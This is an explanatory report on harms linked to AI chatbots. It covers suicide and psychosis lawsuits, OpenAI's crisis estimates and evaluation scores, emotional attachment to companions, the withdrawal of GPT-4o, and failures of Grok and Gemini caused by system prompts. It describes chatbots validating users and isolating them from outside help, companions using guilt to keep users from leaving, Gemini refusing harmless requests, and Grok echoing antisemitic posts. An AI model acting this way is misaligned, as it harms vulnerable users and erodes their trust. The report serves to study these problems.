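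Assistants remembered personal details across conversations more dependably than signs of danger, so one could know a great deal about a person's life and still treat a new conversation as though nothing alarming had happened. In August 2025 OpenAI was still researching how to make ChatGPT respond appropriately when someone expressed suicidal intent in one chat and then opened another. To address this, it announced in May 2026 that a separate model would write short, temporary notes about earlier signs of danger.

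Fiction poses a different problem because an assistant has to judge a user's intent before deciding whether to refuse. Novelists ask legitimate questions about suicide, but a person at risk can present a personal question as research for a story, and the request looks harmless on its own. OpenAI wrote in a May 2026 post that an ordinary request may mean something very different when the user has shown earlier signs of distress. A weakened safeguard fails to take those signs into account.

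An assistant can also treat a sincere statement as play. OpenAI gave the example of a user who has not slept for two nights and enthusiastically says they are invincible and can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might respond as if the user were playing, explore the idea with curiosity and so reinforce it. Character.AI's product is role-play, so its users have fewer cues about where the fiction stops.

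Finally, an assistant can validate users instead of challenging them. According to the complaint, ChatGPT agreed with Alice Carrier when she said that crisis lines did not help, and it also criticised her partner. Each reply may have sounded sympathetic, but together they weakened her trust in two sources of outside help. The simulated user in Chandra and colleagues' study got all her evidence from the assistant, and the complaints describe how a real person might end up in that position. OpenAI has acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency", though it called such instances rare.

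### The lawsuits

Megan Garcia filed the first major case in October 2024, after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Fortune (2026) reports that he had sexualised conversations with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, along with its founders and Google. Character Technologies argued that the US Constitution's protection of free speech covered its chatbots' output.

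In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway rejected that argument and let most of the claims proceed, including wrongful death. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reports that she dismissed one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She also found that the chatbot counted as a product, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). This matters because product liability law lets a plaintiff recover for a defective design without proving that the maker was careless.

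In January 2026, before any jury had heard the case, Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle it together with several similar suits. The filings contained no admission of liability. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that the court then dismissed Garcia's case, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case for good cause.

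Matthew and Maria Raine brought the first such suit against OpenAI in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They alleged that ChatGPT had become his "suicide coach" and had systematically isolated him from his family, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), they argue that ChatGPT was a defective product, less safe than an ordinary customer would expect.

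OpenAI responded in November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's claims that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had described recurring suicidal thoughts from years before he used ChatGPT, and that a full reading of his chats showed ChatGPT did not cause his death. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quotes a passage in which OpenAI also blamed his "misuse" of the product. OpenAI said that its terms prohibit asking for advice about self-harm and tell users not to rely on ChatGPT as their only source of factual information.

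The two sides also argued about the transcripts. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the complaint quoted selected portions that needed more context, and that the company gave the court the full transcripts under seal. In December 2025 OpenAI added that the family had chosen to keep only a small part sealed.

On 6 November 2025, the Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law filed seven more suits. Four concerned people who had died by suicide: Zane Shamblin, 23, Amaurie Lacey, 17, Joshua Enneking and Joe Ceccanti, 48. In the other three, the plaintiffs Hannah Madden, Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin alleged that ChatGPT had caused delusional disorder. Shamblin's complaint alleges that ChatGPT answered one of his last messages with an affectionate farewell.

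The plaintiffs' lawyers say that these seven cases and *Raine* all involve GPT-4o and harm that arose in or after April 2025. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update at the end of that month, but Amaurie Lacey died in June, so the suits also concern the ordinary version of GPT-4o. The plaintiffs list the model's memory, humanlike manner, flattery and constant availability as design choices that fostered dependence.

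In February 2026 a San Francisco judge placed 12 cases under a single judge for their shared preparatory stages. OpenAI supported this and Matthew Raine opposed it, according to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), which paused the cases until the court had assigned a judge. Lawyers for the Carrier family counted 18 coordinated cases by June. In August Judge Ethan Schulman appointed lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). New cases were still joining the proceeding in October.

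In response to the Carrier suit, OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said that the version Alice used is no longer available. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI said more broadly that initial filings often leave out relevant circumstances and that people should reserve judgement until the facts emerge in court.

The October suits widened the range of alleged victims. Tech Justice Law (2026) represents the family of Mathias Habib, who died by suicide at 15. His family says he had no history of mental illness and that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. Two other plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, say months of conversations left them with psychosis, from which they are now recovering.

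Two further suits concern medical advice, which can cause harm more directly. In July 2026 a Florida pastor alleged that inaccurate advice from ChatGPT, often mixed with spiritual guidance, had led him to delay treatment until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). In October the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued over her death, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for tapering off the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive, and had in effect practised medicine without a licence (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

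A single confident, personal-sounding plan could cause either harm if the user follows it instead of seeing a doctor, even without a delusion or a long decline in the safeguards. OpenAI's terms warn against relying on ChatGPT in this way, which may become part of its defence. But state attorneys general allege that the company also promoted ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable".

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety. A legal claim about misleading statements depends largely on what the company said and knew, so the states may not have to prove that a conversation caused a particular death, as private plaintiffs in the wrongful-death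 cases must.

### How many users show signs of crisis

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of the share of weekly ChatGPT users who have such conversations. The last column below assumes 800 million weekly users, because OpenAI reported more than 700 million in August 2025 and more than 900 million in February 2026.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
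|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (including implicit indicators) | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

To produce these figures, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each kind of conversation looks like, had outside clinicians review them, and estimated how much recent traffic matched them. The company called the results an initial analysis and warned that they might change materially as its methods and users changed. Some people appear in more than one row, so adding the rows would count them more than once.

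The main difficulty is that the conditions are rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 500 in every million users are truly at risk, or 0.05%. A detector that finds 90% of them will flag 450 people. If it also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other users, it will add about 1,000 false alarms. The total is 1,450, or 0.145%, nearly three times the true share. OpenAI makes the same point about rare diseases and says it has to accept some false alarms to find enough real cases. Its post does not give its own detector's error rates.

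The estimate of suicidal users probably also misses people who hint at their intentions or hide them, because it counts only explicit indicators. A weekly figure also cannot show how many different people are affected over a year, since the same users may appear every week or new ones may replace them.

OpenAI's later posts, in February and May 2026, gave no new estimates. The October figures still give a useful order of magnitude of hundreds of thousands of people or more in each group every week. They measure distress that people bring to ChatGPT or express while using it, not how often ChatGPT makes that distress worse.

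### How well assistants respond

In the same October post, OpenAI reported testing its models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area, using an automated grader to score the answers against the company's own rules. The version of GPT-5 released in August 2025 complied in 77% of the conversations about suicide and self-harm, but in only 27% of those about other mental health emergencies such as psychosis and mania. The October version complied in 91% and 92%, respectively.

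The gap between the two August scores fits what OpenAI has said about its priorities. Since early 2023, OpenAI had trained its models not to give self-harm instructions, and its early safeguards focused on acute self-harm. Until October 2025, its standard safety tests for new models did not cover emotional reliance or mental health emergencies other than suicide. A model could therefore pass those tests and still respond badly to someone who believed that aircraft were stealing their thoughts.

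Clinicians also compared the updated GPT-5 with GPT-4o and found that the updated GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesirable answers about suicide and self-harm (in a sample of 630) and 39% fewer about other severe symptoms (in a sample of 677). The clinicians agreed with one another on whether an answer was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time, so some of the remaining disagreement over what an assistant should say is among professionals, and better training cannot remove it.

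OpenAI wrote the rules, chose the conversations and published the scores, so independent tests matter. Zhu and colleagues describe a 2025 Stanford study which found that chatbots were often unable to offer appropriate support to users who expressed suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and could make a crisis worse. RAND, a research institute, also studied how chatbots answer questions about suicide, and the study's lead author, Ryan McBain, called for guardrails. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that it is unclear whether chatbots provide treatment, advice or companionship, and that innocuous conversations "can evolve in various directions". Tests that ask one question at a time would miss how a conversation changes, and OpenAI located the weakness in its safeguards there.

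Zhu and colleagues collected 2,428 posts from two Reddit forums, one about the dangers of AI and one about chatbot addiction, and used language models to assign each post a main theme. Harm to mental health or harmful output was the main theme of 56 posts, about 5% of the roughly 1,185 posts behind the published percentages. Addiction and dependence accounted for 176, and relapse and recovery for 153. People who post on such forums have already decided that something is wrong, and the researchers had no information about their age or medical history. The study therefore cannot show how common the harm is or whether a chatbot caused it.

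### The dispute over causation

The lawsuits and the wider debate depend on what would have happened if the person had never used the assistant, or had used a better one, and a transcript of what the assistant wrote cannot show that.

The strongest reason for caution is the base rate of suicide. At 10 suicides per 100,000 people a year, which is close to the worldwide rate, there would be 90,000 suicides a year among ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users, or about 1,700 a week, even if ChatGPT had no effect. Many of those people would have talked to it shortly before they died, and some would have told it how they felt. One would therefore expect a few dozen lawsuits whether the product was harmful, harmless or mildly protective.

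The same arithmetic also makes the small number of cases less reassuring. If ChatGPT raised the suicide rate among its users by 1%, it would cause 900 additional deaths a year. That is far more than the courts have seen, but such a rise would be very hard to detect in national statistics, which change for many other reasons.

The first eight cases all involve GPT-4o in the same period, which plaintiffs can cite as a pattern. This is weaker evidence than it would be if few people had used the model. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o at the time, so most people in crisis who talked to ChatGPT would have been using it. Two organisations are behind seven of the eight cases, and a shared theory of what went wrong may have influenced which clients they chose to represent.

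Transcripts are persuasive because they are detailed, date from before the dispute, and can show an assistant breaking its developer's own rules. They are also selected. A family has to find the conversations, a lawyer has to take the case, and the complaint quotes the worst passages. Conversations in which someone calmed down and called a friend do not reach a court. Disclosure of the whole record, as in *Raine*, corrects for selective quotation but not for which conversations families find or which cases lawyers take.

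A user's prior illness or suicidal thoughts make it harder to tell how much an assistant contributed to the harm, but an assistant can still harm someone already at risk by encouraging a delusion. OpenAI stresses that Adam Raine had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT, while the Habib family says that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for Mathias's death. Lines's suit argues that his bipolar disorder made ChatGPT's conduct more dangerous.

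In an August 2025 post, OpenAI admitted that its safeguards could fail and that ChatGPT could "subtly reinforce" a dangerous belief. It did not say that ChatGPT had caused anyone's illness, although the title of a Psychiatric Times commentary on the post, *OpenAI Finally Admits ChatGPT Causes Psychiatric Harm* (2025), implies a broader admission.

Evidence that assistants help people in crisis is also incomplete. OpenAI says that ChatGPT can be a supportive space, and the 100 referrals in *Raine* show that it often gave the standard advice, but neither shows how often people take that advice. The Reddit users in Noshin and colleagues' study who credited affirmation with helping them were also self-selected. Zhu and colleagues cite research suggesting that abrupt refusals can themselves cause distress. An assistant that ended every conversation about suicide, as requested in the Carrier suit,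 might therefore protect some users but leave others with nobody to talk to.

Randomised experiments like those of Cheng and colleagues have come closer to showing causation, but only for milder effects, such as a reduced willingness to apologise. Researchers could not ethically assign suicidal people to an assistant they expected to be harmful.

A developer could, however, release a safer version to randomly chosen users some weeks or months before the rest, so that nobody receives worse protection than they already had. Researchers would then compare the groups using outcomes recorded outside the chat, such as surveys or hospital records that users had agreed to share. Signs of distress in ChatGPT conversations would be a poor measure, because an assistant that discouraged people from confiding in it would appear to have reduced their distress.

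To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% fall in a suicide rate of 10 per 100,000 a year, a study would need to follow roughly 15 million people in each group for a year. Suicide attempts are much more common than deaths, and a study of an outcome 20 times as common would need about 750,000 people per group. Few outside researchers could recruit that many, but a company whose product has 900 million weekly users could.

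A retrospective study would be easier but less conclusive. Researchers could compare how people used ChatGPT in the days before a crisis with how the same people used it earlier. If use rose beforehand, the assistant might have contributed to the crisis, or the person might have turned to it because they were already getting worse. Studying the effects of the GPT-4o update would avoid this problem, because OpenAI changed the assistant on known dates for reasons unrelated to any individual user's health. But OpenAI began to reverse the update within days, so researchers could detect only a very large effect. Both studies would need usage records that OpenAI holds.

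## Emotional attachment to assistants and companions

Many people grow attached to an AI assistant without reaching the kind of crisis described in the lawsuits. OpenAI uses the term "emotional reliance" for concerning cases, where a user shows signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. Milder attachment may do no harm, and some people say it helps them. But it gives the developer unusual power over the user, because the developer can change or delete the assistant.

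### What produces attachment

Cheng Yu runs a hotpot restaurant in Shandong, China, and often worked until nearly one in the morning. She would then message Ai Rui, an AI character she treated as her boyfriend, to tell him she was finally done. 冷杉RECORD's *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* (2026), a Chinese magazine feature, describes how Ai Rui comforted her about her cracked hands, which she was embarrassed for other people to see. Unlike most friends, an assistant is available at that hour every night and never needs looking after in return.

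Memory and a stable personality turn conversations with an assistant into something like a relationship. When an assistant remembers earlier conversations, the user does not have to explain herself again, and the two build up a shared history. A consistent manner also lets her know what response to expect. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reviews research on the companion app Replika, including a 12-week study of 25 users that found relationships mostly formed gradually, as people told the chatbot more about themselves.

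Chatbots add to this attachment when they describe themselves in human terms. A language model learns from human writing, so it readily produces sentences about missing someone or having had a hard day, and users respond as they would to a person. One user asked a companion for stories about its life as a spy and offered to listen to its experiences. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco et al., 2026) cites an analysis of conversations with users who had come to harm, which found that chatbots were significantly more likely to escalate a romance once the user had started one.

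Companion apps make money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, all of which bring in more when users stay longer and keep coming back. A general assistant can also encourage attachment without anyone planning it, because training on human approval favours replies that make people feel understood.

### Companion apps and general assistants

Replika, Character.AI, Chai, Talkie and PolyBuzz sell conversation with a character, and Replika calls itself "The AI companion who cares". Developers sell ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini mainly as tools for work and information, though some people come to use them as friends or partners. Companion apps sell attachment, whereas in a general assistant it is a side effect that the developer may count as a failure. The two categories can overlap, because general assistants can offer companions too. For example, Doubao, ByteDance's assistant in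 China, had more than 8 million user-made characters in May 2024.

Estimates of how many people use chatbots for emotional support or companionship vary widely with the question asked. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites US surveys which found that 16% of teenagers use chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. Among adults, 10% use them for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. A poll cited in *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) found that 27% of Americans use chatbots for personal matters, but that included relationship advice as well as romantic chats.

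The commercial incentive is clearest when a user tries to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six companion apps by having GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages and then said goodbye, collecting 200 replies to the goodbye from each app. In five of the apps, 37.4% of replies were emotionally manipulative, using tactics such as guilt, a hint of something the user would miss, or a refusal to let the user go. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. None of the replies from the sixth app, Flourish, were manipulative. Flourish is built for wellbeing and run by a public benefit corporation.

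The researchers then tested whether such replies keep people talking. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults talked for 15 minutes to a companion the researchers had built, said goodbye, and received one of six replies. They could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary farewell | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
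| A hint that the companion had one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 |
| A refusal, with the companion grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| A demand for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| A complaint that the user was leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| A plea that the companion needed the user | 42 seconds | 0.93 |

De Freitas and colleagues report up to 14 times more engagement. That ratio is large partly because people who got an ordinary farewell sent almost nothing. The biggest gain was less than a minute and a half. Curiosity explained the effect of the hint, and anger explained many of the extra messages elsewhere, but enjoyment explained none of the increase. In a sample of 250 people who kept writing, 75% said again that they wanted to leave, and many did so politely, as if they might hurt the companion's feelings.

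The audit cannot show that any company intended this. On some apps the researchers talked to popular characters, whose creators or fans may have wanted them to be clingy. The tactics also have a commercial cost, because in a further experiment they made people more inclined to quit the app and speak badly of it.

### What heavy use does to people

The largest study of attachment to a general assistant came from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in early 2025. One half of it, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), examined real usage. The researchers used automated classifiers to search more than 3 million conversations for cues such as affection, loneliness or the assistant's use of pet names, without any human reading the conversations. They also collected 4,076 survey responses.

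Emotional use was rare and concentrated among a small share of users. Among about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, a typical classifier for emotional cues flagged fewer than 1% of most people's conversations. Only the top tenth showed the cues regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. Since the whole group was already some of the heaviest voice users, this top tenth is a very small share of all ChatGPT users. Over time, emotional cues stayed level or declined for most users but rose for a small group. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the model or events in those people's lives had caused the rise.

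The other half was a controlled trial, which Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, report in full. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed it. They asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Each person was randomly assigned text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and also personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. Questionnaires measured four outcomes:

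- loneliness, meaning how isolated a person feels;
- socialising, meaning contact with family and friends;
- emotional dependence, which includes distress at being separated from the chatbot;
- problematic use, meaning compulsive use that damages other parts of life.

On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but socialising slightly less. Those who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier, socialised less, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use. The heaviest users had the worst outcomes, but most participants used the chatbot far less than they did. Average use was 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 27.7 minutes.

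The trial does not show that heavy use caused these outcomes, because participants chose how much to use ChatGPT. The researchers adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, but someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and so talked to ChatGPT more. To test whether heavy use causes these outcomes, researchers would have to randomise the time people spend, for example by capping some people's daily use. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so the average changes could reflect the holidays or the season.

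In randomised comparisons at equal amounts of use, people given either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people given text. This advantage faded with longer daily use. The expressive voice also led people to talk for longer, 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4 for text, so comparing people at equal use leaves out part of that voice's effect.

Two of the trial's findings suggest that a warm, human-sounding assistant is not the whole problem. Text conversations were more emotional than spoken ones, and people disclosed more about themselves in text. Among heavy users, impersonal conversations were associated with more dependence than freely chosen ones. Fang and colleagues suggest that this may be a different kind of dependence, in which people rely on the chatbot for advice and decisions.

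### Measuring harmful reliance

To limit emotional reliance, OpenAI trains its models to encourage contact with other people. In its example, a user says they prefer talking to AI, and the model answers that it is there to add to the good things people offer, not replace them. In OpenAI's October 2025 tests, an automated grader rated 97% of the updated GPT-5's replies on emotional reliance acceptable, up from 50% for the August version. Clinicians also found 42% fewer undesirable replies from the updated model than from GPT-4o.

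Those scores measure what the model writes, and the effect on the user may be different. In the MIT trial, the text version of ChatGPT reminded people of the value of human connection in roughly 23% of its messages, more often than either voice version did. Yet at equal use, its users were lonelier and more dependent than voice users. That comparison was exploratory and cannot show that such reminders fail, but it is a reason to follow users over time as well as grade replies.

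Nguyen and colleagues tried to identify harmful reliance from the users' side of the conversation. They did not consider attachment, intimacy or affection towards an AI harmful in themselves. They defined overreliance as reliance that becomes compulsive or exclusive or reduces a person's autonomy. From earlier research, they drew up a list of 14 behaviours that may indicate overreliance and another of 35 kinds of relational harm, such as distress, dependency or damage to a marriage. They counted an outcome as harm only if the conversation linked it to the AI. Coders applied both lists to 114 conversation histories donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, after setting aside those that were purely fictional role-play.

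At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the histories, and harm appeared in 10.5%, or 12 histories. The first figure depends heavily on two broad categories. Sharing details of one's private life was the most frequent behaviour. Treating the AI as a real companion appeared in the most histories, but it comes close to describing any use of a companion app. Behaviours closer to the researchers' own definition of overreliance were rare. In the whole collection, there were five instances of users saying they had no need to talk to others and one of compulsive return.

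As in OpenAI's data, a few people accounted for most of the signs, with five histories containing 61% of the messages that coders flagged. Language models could detect 12 of the 14 behaviours satisfactorily in at least one set-up, but not the two rarest, compulsive return and having no need of other people. A company that used such a detector today would mostly find people who confide in their chatbot. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend that companies respond to patterns that recur and compound rather than to single messages.

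### Relief from loneliness and the freedom to choose

Companions can make people feel better, at least for a while. In an experiment reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people talked to a chatbot every day for a week. They were less lonely after every session than before it, and on most days less lonely than a control group, whose loneliness also fell. Participants had underestimated how much the chatbot would help. De Freitas and colleagues attribute the benefit to people feeling heard.

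This is compatible with the MIT results. Relief after a short conversation is weak evidence of what months of long ones do, and a week is too short to show whether people gradually stop calling their friends. Some long-term users do describe lasting benefits. Li, a 24-year-old postgraduate in Kunming, chatted for more than five hours a day with a character from a video game. She told Sixth Tone (*China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners*, 2026) that he had pulled her out of self-doubt and made her see that she was "also a worthy person".

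Another argument is that adults should be free to form attachments that other people find odd or unwise, and that a company or regulator needs a better reason than disapproval to override them. OpenAI cites the principle of "treating adults like adults" in planning a version of ChatGPT for over-18s. Julian De Freitas, who led the research on farewells, told Boles that attachment to an AI "is not problematic per se" and can make people more resilient.

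Ifländer and colleagues would reply that a user's satisfaction is weak evidence here, because long use may change what the user wants. Someone accustomed to a companion that never disagrees or has a bad day may come to find ordinary relationships unreasonably hard, and may not notice the change. Friends and partners also change what people want, so this objection is not sufficient on its own. It is stronger when the influence runs mainly one way, from a product whose owner profits from the attachment and bears none of its harms. The family and friends whom a user neglects also never agreed to the arrangement.

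### When the companion changes

In February 2023 Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play from its chatbots, after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors. The change also affected paying adults in other countries, and some experienced it as rejection by a partner. De Freitas and his colleagues treated this change and the August 2025 launch of GPT-5 as natural experiments. They classified 54,861 posts made on Reddit forums about the two products in the 30 days before and after each change.

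Boles reports that the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become someone else. Among posts expressing this kind of loss, about 20% for Replika and 15% for ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

Because the companies chose the dates of the changes, this is better evidence of causation than most. But the posts are not clinical diagnoses, and upset users may have posted more while contented users stayed quiet. GPT-5 also differed from its predecessor in many ways besides warmth, so some of the anger on the ChatGPT forum was probably about performance.

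GPT-4o's case shows how emotional attachment can make a model hard to withdraw. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched the less sycophantic GPT-5. According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, the company reversed the decision within 24 hours after complaints from paying customers. In late September it confirmed that ChatGPT could switch emotional conversations to another model even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's retirement, which took effect on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that newer models offered controls for warmth and enthusiasm. If that percentage includes free users, who could not select GPT-4o, it understates the model's popularity among those who could.

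Not all of the protest came from attachment. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found signs of a personal bond in 402 (27%) of 1,482 posts from the August backlash. Other users had lost a work tool without warning, or objected to losing the choice. Wu collected 61,846 #keep4o posts from 6,270 accounts up to March 2026. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% cited trust or the continuity of a relationship and 29% cited users' rights. Only 2% of the posts Wu could classify were mainly about finding an alternative.

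Users' attachment can also keep a flawed model in service. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional attunement can influence people to oppose its withdrawal, which makes the attachment a safety concern. Opposition from GPT-4o's users kept it available for six more months, despite its record of sycophancy.

The broadest test so far is in China, where rules that took effect on 15 July 2026 forbid human-like AI services to pander excessively to users or induce emotional dependence that harms their real relationships. As quoted by 冷杉RECORD, the rules ban virtual partners for minors but not for adults. Even so, Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen removed user-made companions altogether the day they took effect. One user, Cheng Yu, was deciding on dinner with her AI companion, Ai Rui, when she received a notice that he had been deleted.

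One of the users Sixth Tone interviewed, Chen, had built a companion modelled on her former boyfriend and exchanged more than 35,000 messages with it. The companion became an addiction and kept her from moving on, which is the harm the rules were meant to prevent. But when it disappeared, she was overcome with grief and paid for a copy on another platform.

The usual remedy for a faulty product is to withdraw it quickly, which works best before people become attached to it. OpenAI could reverse the April 2025 update within days with little harm to anyone. By August, however, GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. Since these relationships tend to form over weeks, a developer that tests for emotional reliance only after a popular release may be too late to withdraw the model without hurting users who have become attached.

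Companies can still make later withdrawals easier or harder on users. Chen Yu, who researches AI companionship at Fudan University, argues that platforms should let users save memories, move their characters elsewhere and mourn them. Doubao gave people three months to transfer characters to a sister app, though many doubted that the copies would be the same. In October 2026, supporters of GPT-4o were asking OpenAI to publish the retired model's weights so that anyone could run it, according to the Chinese technology report *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (量子位, 2026). Nobody could then take the model away from them, but OpenAI could no longer correct its behaviour or add safeguards to the copies.

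## Harm caused by developers' own instructions and content policies

Some harms followed from a rule that someone at the company had written, either in the system prompt or in the content policy. By contrast, ChatGPT's flattery and its less safe responses in longer conversations emerged from training, without anyone at OpenAI deciding on them. The best-documented cases of harm from written rules come from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which makes the chatbot Grok, and from Meta, which runs chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp.

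### How a few lines change an assistant

When a user sends a message, the developer's servers combine it with the system prompt, any saved memories or search results, and the conversation so far. The model computes its reply from the combined text. The system prompt therefore affects the model in much the same way as the user's words, but it carries more weight because developers train their models to rank instructions by source. OpenAI's Model Spec puts the company's own rules first, then those of businesses that build on its models, then the user's.

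A system prompt can override most of the habits a model learned in training, because those habits are only defaults. For example, a normally polite model will be rude if instructed to be. The prompt can also give the assistant a character, forbid a subject, or specify which sources to consult. It cannot supply knowledge or skill that the model lacks, and it has much less effect on the refusals a developer has trained most heavily, such as those about weapons.

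The system prompt is text on a server, so an edit can take effect with the next reply to every user. OpenAI relied on this speed to curb GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025, but mistakes spread just as quickly. A developer can release a new prompt without the launch tests that a new model goes through, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would not ordinarily require tests for a prompt change.

A content policy affects a model more slowly. Staff and contractors consult it when they write example conversations, rate answers and decide how strict the classifiers should be. The model can then learn a bad rule, and deleting the rule from the policy will not undo that learning.

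### An early case of overcorrection

In February 2024, people who asked Google's Gemini for pictures of German soldiers in 1943 received images of soldiers of several ethnicities in Nazi-era uniforms. Requests for pictures of America's founding fathers produced similar errors. On 22 February, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice-president, said Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. He said the model had also become far more cautious than intended and refused some harmless requests.

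Google was trying to correct the known tendency of image generators to depict people in stereotyped ways, but the correction also applied to requests that its designers had not considered. Users reported that Gemini added words about ethnicity to their requests before passing them to the image generator. Google spoke only of "tuning" and did not publish the instructions, so it is unclear how much of the problem came from written rules and how much from training.

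### The unauthorised change to Grok

Grok replies publicly on X, Musk's social network, when users mention its account. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed that account's system prompt. Grok then began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* quotes an exchange in which a user asked about the baseball player Max Scherzer's salary and got an account of the "white genocide" debate. The replies stopped within a few hours, and someone deleted many of them.

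More than a day later, xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, against the company's policies and values. It did not publish the wording of the modification. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI did not say what had happened to the people responsible. The company also blamed the change for a later reply in which Grok expressed doubt that the Nazis had murdered six million Jews.

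In the statement, which the South African news site IT-Online reproduced, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site, where the public could comment on every change. It also promised constant monitoring and new measures to stop employees from editing the prompt without review.

xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, and the person who made the edit had got around it, as Renée DiResta, who studies online manipulation, noted at the time. The failure was therefore one of access. Software companies commonly prevent this by setting up the live system to reject any change that a second person has not approved. Had xAI done so, one employee could not have made the change alone.

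### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

Eight weeks later, Grok's account praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI explained this incident much more fully, saying that an update to the code behind the account had brought back old instructions that were no longer supposed to be in use. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the update was live for 16 hours.

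To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, which means removing parts of the prompt in turn and checking whether the behaviour continues. The company's statement, as quoted by Willison (2025), identified three passages:

- Grok should "tell it like it is" and not worry about offending politically correct people.
- Grok should work out the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply.
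- Grok should reply "just like a human", keep the reply engaging, and not repeat information already in the post.

Each of these instructions could pass for ordinary style advice, but Grok was replying to threads on X, and some of those threads were antisemitic. There, the instruction to reflect the tone of the post became an instruction to sound antisemitic, and the other two made a bland or disapproving reply less likely. xAI concluded that the instructions had led Grok to set aside its core values in some circumstances to make its replies engaging.

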